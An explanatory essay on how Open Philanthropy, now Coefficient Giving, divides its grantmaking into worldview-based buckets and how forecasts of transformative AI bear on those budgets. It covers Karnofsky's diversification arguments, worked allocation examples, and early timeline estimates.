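# AI Timelines and Worldview Diversification at Open Philanthropy

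## What are Open Philanthropy's cause buckets, and why do AI timelines matter to them?

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser that researches causes, recommends grants and evaluates their results. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. It funds malaria nets, campaigns for cage-free eggs, housing advocacy, defences against pandemics and research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The organisation divides its capital into buckets, each of which funds a group of related causes by its own standards, instead of ranking all causes on one scale.

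Part of that division rests on moral questions, such as how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a human's. The factual question of when AI will become powerful enough to remake society also bears on nearly every bucket, and the organisation's staff have given very different answers to it.

### Who recommends and who decides

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities with strong evidence that they save or improve the most lives per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Alexander Berger, now Open Philanthropy's chief executive, recalls in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the aim was to apply GiveWell's focus on cost-effectiveness to areas with less evidence and to riskier bets. The project later became Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell (2017) dates its independence to June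 2017.

Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, explains that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. It relies on Open Philanthropy's research. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, and spent only about $4 million on its other interests. Staff investigate and recommend grants, which are then awarded by several legal entities, including the Good Ventures Foundation and a public charity. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell also sit on it. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore have the final say on how their money is divided, and a staff member's forecast about AI can influence the budget only as advice.

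According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave a record total of over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026, it had given $7 billion since it began and was on pace to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The organisation's new name reflects the role of outside donors, since a coefficient multiplies the term next to it. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the name, it also turned its programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join.

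### The buckets and the people who run them

In June 2021, Open Philanthropy divided its management along the main split in its portfolio. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and launched GiveWell Labs, promoted Berger to run Open Philanthropy jointly with him. Karnofsky kept the "longtermist" side, which focused on the very long-run future and covered risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and efforts to draw more people into such work. Berger took "Global Health and Wellbeing", which covered global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform.

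The two sides judged grants differently. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky wrote that a longtermist grant had to raise the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, while a Global Health and Wellbeing grant had to increase health or wellbeing, with health measured in something like years of life. He expected the health side to show recognisable results within about ten years, but warned that some key premises on the longtermist side might stay unclear for decades. Open Philanthropy later renamed the longtermist side Global Catastrophic Risks.

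Coefficient Giving doesn't measure all its causes on a single scale because, as Berger argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, most exchange rates between such different goals lead to all-or-nothing results. If averting a year of animal suffering is worth anything close to a year of human life, all the money goes to animals, because one dollar can avert ten years of animal suffering while saving a human life costs around $5,000. If no amount of animal suffering compares, animals get nothing. So the organisation budgets by how much weight it puts on each underlying worldview or value, a practice that Karnofsky set out and that is called worldview diversification. Within the health bucket, it converts different outcomes into common terms. For catastrophic risks, it finds formal estimates for single grants less useful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and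 ranking, so a changed view about AI can help or hurt a grant's chances without any change to a formal estimate.

The leadership has changed since 2021. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, and Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, announced that he would become Director of AI Strategy. Karnofsky left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited him with changing his mind and leading the organisation to put substantially more weight on global catastrophic risks than it had at first. Emily Oehlsen, the president, now oversees the work on those risks. Otis Reid, who arrived in 2021, is Executive Director of Global Health and Wellbeing. He once led the team that compares causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Otis Reid*.

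Three researchers did much of the thinking about AI:

- Ajeya Cotra joined in July 2016. One of her early projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra*, was to work out how worldview diversification could guide actual budgets, so she knew both halves of this subject. She led the technical AI safety programme in 2024 and, as METR's *Ajeya Cotra* records, helped with strategy for AI giving in 2025. METR, her present employer, measures what AI systems can do.
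- Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, came full-time at the start of 2019 and eventually led the Worldview Investigations team. In a farewell post Carlsmith recalled a summary of the hypotheses it examined: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He went on to the AI company Anthropic.
- Tom Davidson was publishing with the foundation by mid-2021, when Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed whether world output might come to grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. His profile at his current employer, Forethought's *Tom Davidson*, gives his old title as Senior Research Fellow.

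All three left in 2025, but Claire Zabel stayed. She joined in August 2015 as a research analyst, and from 2018 to 2024 she ran the team that builds up the catastrophic-risk field. She now heads the Short Timelines Special Projects team, which looks for initiatives that are "especially helpful if transformative AI is developed soon", according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*.

"AI soon" is a factual claim, true or false regardless of one's values, yet Open Philanthropy gave the study of it to Carlsmith's team, which has "worldview" in its name. The name hints at the difficulty of separating factual beliefs from values in what the organisation calls a worldview.

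### Five terms

The *expected value* of a grant is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one in a hundred chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of 50 lives. Berger used this reasoning to explain the early AI grants to Smith, saying that the probability was low but the outcome was so big that it justified the attention.

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone willing to take either side of an even bet on rain tomorrow has a 50% credence that it will rain.

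*Diminishing returns* set in when each further dollar does less good than the one before. The first grant to a new field may let its most obvious founder work on it full time, while the thirtieth goes to a project less promising than the twenty-nine already funded. This is why a funder does not put all its money into its best cause. Berger writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that the organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within, and sometimes across, cause areas. This means that if the next dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, money should move to the first until the difference disappears.

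*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If AI pushed economic growth above 30% a year, the figure in Davidson's report, the world economy would double in under three years, which would surely count as transformative.

An *AI timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. One person might put 20% on arrival by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 15% on no arrival this century. People usually give only the median, so "she expects it in five years" means she puts 50% on arrival within five years.

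### Two grantmakers with the same values

Suppose that Nora and Felix work for the same foundation. They agree about the worth of a life saved today and about the worth of a long human future. They even agree that transformative AI carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. But Nora expects it in five years and Felix in forty. (All the numbers in their story are invented, to show the mechanism.)

Nora and Felix disagree most about AI safety. A $10 million research programme might need three years to produce results, which would then apply to systems built over the following seven. Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives in that window, and Felix thinks there is a 5% chance. This difference in forecasts makes the programme worth ten times as much to her as to him, without any disagreement about ethics.

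They would also pick different projects. One example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the effort that became MATS, for $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project of some people connected with a Stanford initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, by 2026 it ran several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars. Felix has good reason to fund more early-stage projects like that. Nora would worry that a project started today would mature after the date she has in mind, and would rather pay established teams to test existing AI models. Shorter timelines can also weaken the case for some AI safety funding. If Nora's median were one year instead of five, most of a three-year programme would come too late, and she might drop it too.

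Their timelines affect how they see pandemic preparedness in more than one way. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 0.5% chance of striking in any given year. The chance is then about 2.5% over Nora's five years and about 18% over Felix's forty. If neither of them tries to guess what buildings will need after transformative AI, equipment that cleans the air in buildings looks better to Felix, because it is slow to install and useful for decades. Nora has her own reason to care about pandemics, since AI might help someone design a pathogen. In her interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna says the organisation funds tests of AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. Nora might therefore spend as much as Felix on biosecurity, but on a stockpile of respirators that is ready next year.

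Nora and Felix nearly agree on the value of malaria nets. A net protects people for a few years after it is delivered, and both grantmakers expect to have at least that much time. Suppose it saves a child who would live another 60 years, barring catastrophe. Nora allows for a 10% chance that catastrophe cuts those years to five, which leaves an expected 54.5. Felix allows for the same 10% chance that it cuts them to 40, which leaves 58. The difference is about 6%, far too small to matter next to their tenfold gap over AI safety. They would disagree more about a malaria vaccine due in fifteen years, because Nora might expect AI to have transformed medicine before then. If Nora wants to take money away from nets, it is because she thinks the same dollar could do more elsewhere, not because she thinks nets work badly.

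### Separate budgets or one estimate

The foundation has $100 million and assigns 50% credence to each grantmaker's timeline. How should it divide the money between nets and AI safety?

This example assumes that every $10 million the foundation spends on nets does one unit of good, however many nets it buys. The first AI safety programme, which also costs $10 million, does ten units of good if transformative AI arrives in the programme's window and none otherwise. Returns diminish, so each further programme does three-quarters as much good as the one before.

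If the foundation treats the two timelines as separate views, each with its own budget, Nora and Felix get $50 million each. Nora expects five units of value from her first programme and about 1.6 from her fifth, so she spends all of hers on AI safety. Felix expects only half a unit from even the first programme, so he spends his on nets.

If the foundation instead averages 50% and 5% into one probability-weighted estimate, it gives transformative AI a 27.5% chance of arriving in the window. The first programme is then worth 2.75 units, the fourth about 1.2 and the fifth less than one, which makes the fifth worth less than nets. The foundation therefore gives $40 million to AI safety and $60 million to nets.

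That is not a big difference, and AI gets less under the single estimate than under separate budgets. But the single-estimate allocation is much more sensitive to how quickly the value of successive programmes falls. If each programme is worth nine-tenths of the last instead of three-quarters, all $100 million goes to AI safety under the single estimate, while the split between separate budgets stays even.

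The argument for using one estimate is that Nora and Felix disagree about a fact. Berger divided the portfolio because there was no good common unit for comparing things as different as animal suffering and human survival, but Nora and Felix already have a common unit. Averaging is the usual way to handle uncertainty about a date, and not averaging leaves money where, by the foundation's own best guess, it does less good.

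The case for separate budgets is that the best guess may be very poor. Nobody can check a probability estimate for transformative AI against a long record of similar events, and a modest error in it, or in the rate at which returns diminish, could move the entire budget. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger quotes a co-founder's warning, "If you’re maximizing X, you’re asking for trouble by default." That warning was about choosing what to value, and it is hard to say whether it also applies to a disputed forecast.

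Nora and Felix are more realistic than they seem. Berger writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, and that people with short timelines had predicted much better than he had. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the urgency of AI had become very real to her, but that her sense of urgency about global health had not diminished by comparison. A foundation can act on both of her convictions without weighing one against the other if it keeps separate budgets, or if its total budget is growing fast, whichever method it uses. Nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving had a higher budget in 2026, and in such a year outsiders can't easily tell whether a new belief about AI has cost any other cause money.

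## How does worldview diversification divide the money?

In December 2016 Open Philanthropy had reasons to split its money among several causes, but no method for dividing it. Karnofsky gave the reasons in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. A funder practises worldview diversification by putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal shares, behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

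Karnofsky describes uncertainty between worldviews as a mix of three kinds of uncertainty that are hard to separate. Empirical uncertainty is about facts, such as how many hens a campaign frees from cages. Normative uncertainty is about values, such as whether a hen's suffering matters. Methodological uncertainty is about how to handle uncertainty itself, such as whether to trust a calculation when most of its inputs are guesses.

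Karnofsky gave examples of worldviews in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Worldview diversification*. One person might accept total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and conclude that preventing global catastrophes matters most because so many future lives depend on it. Another might accept the same ethics but think that our effects on the far future are too hard to predict, and so prefer measurable improvements now. These two people share the same values but have different worldviews because they disagree about how predictable those effects are.

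### The argument for a single cause

Karnofsky took the case against diversifying seriously and illustrated it by comparing malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each.

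Anyone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's would then find the campaigns 10,000 times better than nets. Someone who values the human's year a hundred times more would still find the campaigns a hundred times better. One of the two causes is far better than the other on almost any view of how much hens matter, which is the all-or-nothing result that Berger described.

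If one cause is probably far better than the rest, there is a case for funding only that cause. A worldview with only a 1% chance of being right is still worth 100 times as much as the others in expectation if it would be 10,000 times better when right. Investors diversify partly because they fear ruin, but a foundation doesn't face anything like bankruptcy when its grants fail. Karnofsky accepted this point about risk. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, meaning it would choose a small chance of enormous good over a safe but smaller benefit if the expected value was higher.

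Karnofsky resisted the conclusion because he doubted the estimates themselves. Intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it, and he could imagine any of several worldviews looking best after more careful thought. Some people argue that the stakes are so high that a funder should focus on the far future even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so are wrong. Karnofsky replied that he was also unsure about that whole way of modelling expected value. Given this doubt, he thought of the plausible worldviews as being "in the same ballpark of expected value". He admitted that he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally, and it fits poorly with a calculation in which hens win by 10,000 to one or lose completely. His main argument for diversifying depends heavily on this uncertainty, because it works only if the worldviews are fairly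 close in expected value.

### Ten worldviews

That argument also needs diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk. Beyond that point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. (He made an exception for cash transfers to the global poor, which can absorb far more money before returns fall.)

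Suppose a funder has ten equal sums of money to divide among ten worldviews. One sum does five units of good in the best worldview and one unit in each of the other nine, so giving one sum to each does 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting all ten sums into the best worldview does only twice as much good as putting in one, or 10 units. Spreading the money does 1.4 times as much good, even though the funder knows which worldview is best.

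The result depends on how much better the best worldview is:

| Best worldview compared with each of the others | Good done by spreading equally | Good done by concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as good | 14 | 10 |
| 9 times as good | 18 | 18 |
| 100 times as good | 109 | 200 |

Only the first row comes from Karnofsky, but the others are consistent with his warning that a lead of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

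Many other divisions lie between these two extremes. Suppose that ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, which is more than Karnofsky claimed. Spending *y* on a worldview that is *k* times as good as the others then does *k* × *y*^0.3 units of good (the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 2). Total good is highest when the last dollar does equal good under every worldview, which happens when spending is proportional to *k*^1.43. For *k* = 5, the best worldview should therefore get ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53% of the money, and the total good rises to about 15.7 units. For *k* = 100, its share is about 99%. Maximizing expected value can therefore justify diversification without arguments from moral philosophy, but the right amount depends on *k*, which nobody knows.

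Karnofsky then allowed for large mistakes by supposing that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units at the relevant margin and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money yields at least 1,008 units, because the funder is certain to have backed the exceptional worldview. Concentrating it yields about 208 on average, because the funder's favourite has a one in ten chance of being the exceptional one, and ten times the money only doubles the value. Diversifying then looks nearly five times as good. However, the example assumes that the exceptional worldview is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the funder's judgement about which is best doesn't help to find it.

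Karnofsky was not sure that this kind of calculation made sense. If worldviews rest on different moral values, the good done under one may not be comparable with the good done under another, and "14 units" would then be a sum of quantities that can't be meaningfully added.

### A bargain made in ignorance

Karnofsky's second argument avoids adding them. He imagines ten people with different values who will never persuade one another, and who must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will have it. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it, though Karnofsky noted that his set-up differed from the original. The ten might agree that anyone who ends up vastly richer than the rest will put some money into each person's favourite cause, up to the point where returns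 diminish.

Under his assumption about returns, the bargain means the rich person achieves half of what they could have by their own standards, since their cause gets one sum and does one unit of good instead of two. Everyone else gets one unit instead of nothing. If each of the ten is equally likely to become rich, each expects 0.2 units without the bargain and one unit with it. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter account for general readers, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split the winnings.

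Open Philanthropy already knows that it holds the money, so it never made such a bargain, but the argument is that it should act as if it had. Someone who holds only one of the ten sets of values has little selfish reason to agree to the bargain after the draw. Karnofsky considered it a good guide anyway, especially for a funder torn between the ten sets of values.

He also listed more practical benefits. Hiring people across several causes creates option value, the worth of being able to change course later. If a different worldview looks best in ten years, experienced staff will already be working on the causes it favours. A diverse organisation is also useful to donors with different beliefs, can apply lessons from one field to another, and is more likely to have some successes by which outsiders can judge it. An organisation that made only long-shot bets in a single field might have no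 successes, even if every grant was wise.

Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to a person giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, since small donors do not exhaust the best opportunities in a field. He also did not recommend it to someone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

### From one benchmark to several buckets

In its early years Open Philanthropy used a single benchmark for all its grants. According to its *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later (2016 Update)*, it recommended a grant when the grant seemed a better use of money than direct cash transfers, within an annual budget that it first set at 5% of available capital. In Open Philanthropy's January 2018 update on cause prioritisation, Karnofsky explained why it was giving up this approach.

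In what the update calls the "default approach", a funder uses a common metric, such as lives improved, to estimate how much good each grant would do per dollar. The funder makes the grant if it would do more good per dollar than the funder's last dollar would, and otherwise saves the money. The alternative is to divide the capital into buckets, each with its own metric and its own last dollar.

Karnofsky named three worldviews as the main candidates for buckets:

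- The longtermist view judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation.
- The near-termist, human-centric view looks for benefits to people that one could in principle observe within about 50 years, and gives animals no weight.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive view uses a similar period but gives most relevant species of fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a human's moral weight.

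He thought that a longtermist who cared about animals and one who did not would fund nearly the same things, so they could share a bucket.

The default approach is to assign probabilities to these views and average them. Suppose a funder is 50% confident that a chicken counts for 1% of a human and 50% confident that it counts for nothing. On average, the chicken counts for 0.5% of a human. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens is then worth as much as one that helps 1,500 people by the same amount each, so it beats a grant that helps only 1,000 people. Karnofsky had four objections to this approach.

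The first is that the answer depends on the unit. The calculation above fixed the value of a human and measured a chicken's value against it. If we fix the value of a chicken instead, a human is worth up to 100 chickens under the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number under the human-centric view. The average of the two is also astronomical, so all the money moves from chickens to people, even though the funder's beliefs and probabilities have not changed. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive, because the animal-inclusive view seems to imply that there is more at stake in the world, but he had no clear principle for choosing it.

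He also thought the default approach begged the question. Some people favour the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight that come mostly from ignorance. Putting their doubt into such an estimate and accepting the result, however radical, assumes that their distrust is mistaken. The same applies to people who are suspicious of speculation about the far future. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a note that offers a formal route to diversification when the value of money in each cause is unknown, quotes Berger expressing this attitude more casually, saying "I just trust philosophy a little bit less."

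The third objection was about the organisation's own position. The default approach would probably have sent nearly all the money to animal causes, or to the long-term future once longtermism was considered. Open Philanthropy wanted to influence how philanthropists in general make decisions, and Karnofsky believed it would be much less likely to do so if it funded only one small, unusual field. A foundation that worked only on rare catastrophes would also struggle to learn from its results, because it could seldom observe any.

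The last objection comes from a hypothetical case of Karnofsky's. A foundation has $100 million to spend. Campaigns for hens improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and GiveWell's charities improve one human-year for $500. If a chicken-year is worth 0.5% of a human-year, the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities. The foundation then gets a chance to improve two million human-years for $1 million, perhaps by funding a treatment for a rare disease that nobody else will fund. This is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. But the same $1 million spent on hens would improve the equivalent of five million human-years, so a foundation following the default approach would turn the treatment down.

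Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. He proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle, by which a funder gives up an ordinary amount of good under one plausible worldview to do an extraordinary amount under another. Someone committed to the common metric could answer that five million is more than two million, so the intuition is mistaken. But the principle seems too generous only to someone who trusts the 0.5% figure, and the first objection is a reason to doubt that figure.

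An even split between buckets would pay for the treatment at once. Karnofsky used an even split as a starting point but called it blunt and unprincipled. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, he said buckets were meant to avoid a problem with using a common metric. Such a metric must include a guess at how many future people an extinction would prevent from existing, and that guess "ends up taking over the whole model".

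### What determines the size of a bucket

The 2018 update contains no formula for the shares, but it does name four things that should affect them.

The division depends first on credence, so if longtermism seems much more plausible than near-termism, its bucket should be larger. Karnofsky suggested making each worldview's funding roughly proportional to the probability that one would endorse it after long reflection. Nobody can carry out that process, so in practice this probability is a judgement.

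The next input is the total value at stake under each worldview. Suppose a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but the best grants under B, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as the best grants under A if A is right. Dividing the money by credence gives B 20%. Multiplying credence by value gives A 0.8 and B 200, a ratio of 250 to one, so the default approach would give B almost everything. Karnofsky expected to compromise by giving B more than its credence alone implied but less than the default approach would. He did not say where between 20% and nearly 100% B's share should fall.

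Deals between worldviews are the most unusual part of the scheme. Karnofsky imagined the longtermist and near-termist views as two agents who could trade. For example, they might agree that longtermists get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing permanently within 100 years turns out to be above some level, and near-termists get extra if it turns out to be below another.

A made-up example shows how both agents could gain. Each starts with $50 million and thinks high and low risk are equally likely. A longtermist dollar does three units of good if the risk is high and one if it is low, while a near-termist dollar always does one. They agree that the longtermist will get $70 million if the risk is high and $25 million if it is low. The near-termist gets the rest, $30 million or $75 million, and so expects $52.5 million instead of $50 million. The longtermist expects to do 117.5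 million units of good instead of 100 million.

A *fairness agreement* applies such a deal after the fact. Even if the two agents never made the deal, Open Philanthropy can honour it now if they would have agreed to it before they knew the risk. A worldview's bucket grows if its opportunities turn out stronger than expected and shrinks if they turn out weaker. New facts can therefore move money between buckets even if nobody's moral views have changed.

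It is hard to decide what counts as a surprise, because that depends on what the imaginary agents would have expected before they knew anything about the major risks, and different starting points give different deals. Karnofsky mentioned several techniques from the literature on bargaining and moral uncertainty. One is to adjust each worldview's scale of value so that differences in how widely their values vary do not decide the outcome. Another is to take account of other donors. If two worldviews are equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy already follows one of them, there is a case for giving more to the other. He described Open Philanthropy as "quite unsettled" about how to identify these deals.

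The fourth input is practical need. Some spending may be worthwhile even if it isn't the top priority under any worldview. For example, a science programme gives every other programme access to good advisers, and a policy programme builds experience that would be hard to acquire quickly.

To advise Good Ventures, staff would weigh all this, write down the allocations they preferred, and discuss their differences, perhaps using a shared spreadsheet that showed the median answer for each parameter.

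### Agents or probabilities

A funder can treat worldviews as agents with different goals, who divide the money and make deals, or as empirical beliefs, assigning each a probability and calculating the expected value of every grant. Open Philanthropy did not choose between these models in the update, but planned to consider how appropriate each was for each disagreement.

In a footnote, Karnofsky made an exception that depends on why a person gives chickens no weight. He was willing to give a bucket to people who do so because of a moral belief that we have special obligations to humans, or because they distrust estimates of moral weight. But others might give chickens no weight because they think chickens are not conscious in any way that matters. Karnofsky saw no evidence that could justify high confidence in this view, and he wrote that the default approach *would* be appropriate for handling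 uncertainty about it.

This rule is hard to apply because most worldviews, as Karnofsky defines them, mix facts, values and methods. Some people hold near-termism, for example, because they doubt that creating happy future people is as good as helping existing ones. Others hold it because predictions about the far future have a poor record, or are at least widely believed to. The second reason is in principle open to evidence, and Open Philanthropy was studying the historical record of such predictions. A funder who wanted to apply the rule strictly would have to take the factual part out of each worldview and average over it, leaving only the values and methods to justify separate buckets. Karnofsky did not propose this. He expected to end up somewhere between the two models' answers, because it was unclear where values were truly incommensurable.

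*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) discusses the same choice. One option is to treat the worldviews as agents that could negotiate with each other. Alternatively, worldview diversification might be an attempt to approximate expected value by people who can't estimate relative values well. Sempere argues that in that case it is a fairly imperfect approximation, and the funder should try to estimate the relative values of projects and equalise marginal returns across causes and years. This is a strong argument against buckets wherever the estimates can be improved. It is less effective against Karnofsky's unit problem, because better estimates on either scale would not help the funder choose between the scales.

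### The budgets that Open Philanthropy expected

Although the method was unfinished, Karnofsky listed some likely results for the following one to five years:

- Longtermist buckets would together receive at least 50% of available capital.
- "Straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations, would receive about 10%.
- Policy work would receive at least $50 million a year.
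- Scientific research would also receive at least $50 million a year.
- Farm animal welfare would receive a substantial amount, no less than at the time, but how much it would grow was "a very open question".

The longtermist share was the largest, even though Karnofsky's intuitions leaned against the population ethics behind it. He thought there was an "easily over 10%" chance that he would change his mind and come to believe, for example, that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today implied. Stakes that large can justify substantial funding even at a modest credence. He also thought longtermism would do well under fairness agreements, because few other philanthropists funded it and because, if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were correct, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future.

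Straightforward charity had a different justification. Karnofsky wanted some giving that plainly helped people in need and did not depend on exotic claims. He thought his earlier self, before years of thinking about AI, would have distrusted a foundation without it. Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld generally did not share that reasoning, but they shared the intuition that a significant allocation was important and would probably have agreed that it guarded against self-deception. Karnofsky considered less than 1% clearly too small and more than half clearly too large. He wanted the total to reach a threshold, so if other buckets already sent 10% to such charities, no top-up was necessary.

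These percentages are shares of all the capital that Open Philanthropy expected to give away over its lifetime, so a bucket with a small share can still receive a large part of one year's grants. Open Philanthropy divided the 10% into two halves. One half guaranteed straightforward charity 5% of total giving every year. The other was a flexible fund that GiveWell could spend quickly or slowly. GiveWell chose close to the fastest pace on offer, which would have emptied the fund in about five years. After deducting other support for GiveWell and checking that the change from the previous year was not too large, Open Philanthropy arrived at $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

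Open Philanthropy also expected its giving to grow when it set the minimums for policy and science. At the time of the fireside chat it had been giving a little over $100 million a year, and the two minimums alone came to $100 million. Some grants could count twice, though, such as research that was good science and also reduced the risk of pandemics.

Each bucket now needed its own benchmark for the last dollar spent. Cash transfers remained the benchmark for near-termist work on humans. For longtermist work, Karnofsky told MacAskill that staff had looked for something that could absorb almost unlimited money, and had settled on technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. They guessed that it could absorb more than $10 billion, at a cost of $245 trillion for each extinction prevented. That is $35,000 per death averted among the seven billion people then alive,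 without counting smaller pandemics or future generations. Karnofsky called the figure a guess and the analysis very questionable, and he expected most longtermist grants to do better. There was no estimate yet for animal welfare.

Budgets would not follow these calculations immediately. Open Philanthropy preferred to set a fairly stable budget for each cause and leave individual grants to specialists, who knew their own field but could not easily compare it with others. If it decided to change a cause's budget, it might spread the change over several years, especially if the change was a cut. This "smoothing" protects grantees and lets staff plan, but it also means a change of mind among the leadership may take years to appear in spending.

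### The restatement under a new name

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which the organisation published under its new name, lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing generally favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk is about preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
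- Scientific and Technological Progress emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that compound over time.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals other than humans.

The list differs from the one in 2018. Science, which had been a practical bucket useful to every worldview, is now a worldview itself. Catastrophic risk has replaced longtermism, and a person can want to prevent an extraordinary disaster without any theory about the value of future generations. Straightforward charity no longer appears separately.

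The order of the arguments has changed too. In 2016 Karnofsky began with expected value and raised incommensurable values as a complication for it. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurability the most compelling argument and puts expected value second, as a reason to diversify even if a single scale existed. It rejects a common unit of value, such as the value of saving a human life today. Someone who cares most about reciprocity and shared social bonds disagrees with someone who adds up welfare across all sentient beings about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. Coefficient Giving concedes that incommensurability is controversial in philosophy.

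Coefficient Giving therefore says that it generally allocates money by how credible or well-supported it finds each worldview overall. This gives credence more weight than in 2018, when Karnofsky also wanted to allow for value at stake and for fairness agreements, since the restatement includes neither. Under a rule of credibility alone, worldview B in the 80%/20% example would get a fifth of the money however large its stakes. But the page is a short explanation for donors who want advice on dividing their gifts, and Coefficient Giving does not claim a precise formula. It also accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard, and that it might choose differently if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better than the rest.

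The definition of a worldview still covers more than values. Coefficient Giving writes that judgements between worldviews also involve "different empirical beliefs and different strategic approaches to impact". Its main argument for separate budgets is that more information cannot resolve a disagreement about values. That argument does not apply to empirical beliefs, because more information can resolve a disagreement about facts, including one about when transformative AI will arrive.

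## What did the foundation's timeline research estimate, and how?

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky estimated in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also yield a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. He thought AI would probably have been a focus area without this estimate, but not such a high priority. Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as at least 10% by 2036, and conceded that the prospect of such a massive change within decades was "very contentious".

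The estimate came mostly from conversations. In the years that followed, the foundation's researchers tried to replace those conversations with explicit models.

### The 10% floor

Karnofsky described several developments that would probably count as transformative:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
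- AI that could do the work behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI technology powerful enough to drive a change of that size directly.

An AI could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities, for example by speeding up science and doing little else. More kinds of AI could therefore count as transformative than as "artificial general intelligence", which means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

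Karnofsky looked at expert surveys first. He considered the one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014 the most useful. In it, researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years he was considering. But he suspected that respondents had given their answers without much thought, and that people who respond to such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about AI. On the other hand, respondents might have overlooked how quickly money and researchers were entering the field. He also considered estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, but thought they had little bearing on what AI would be able to do.

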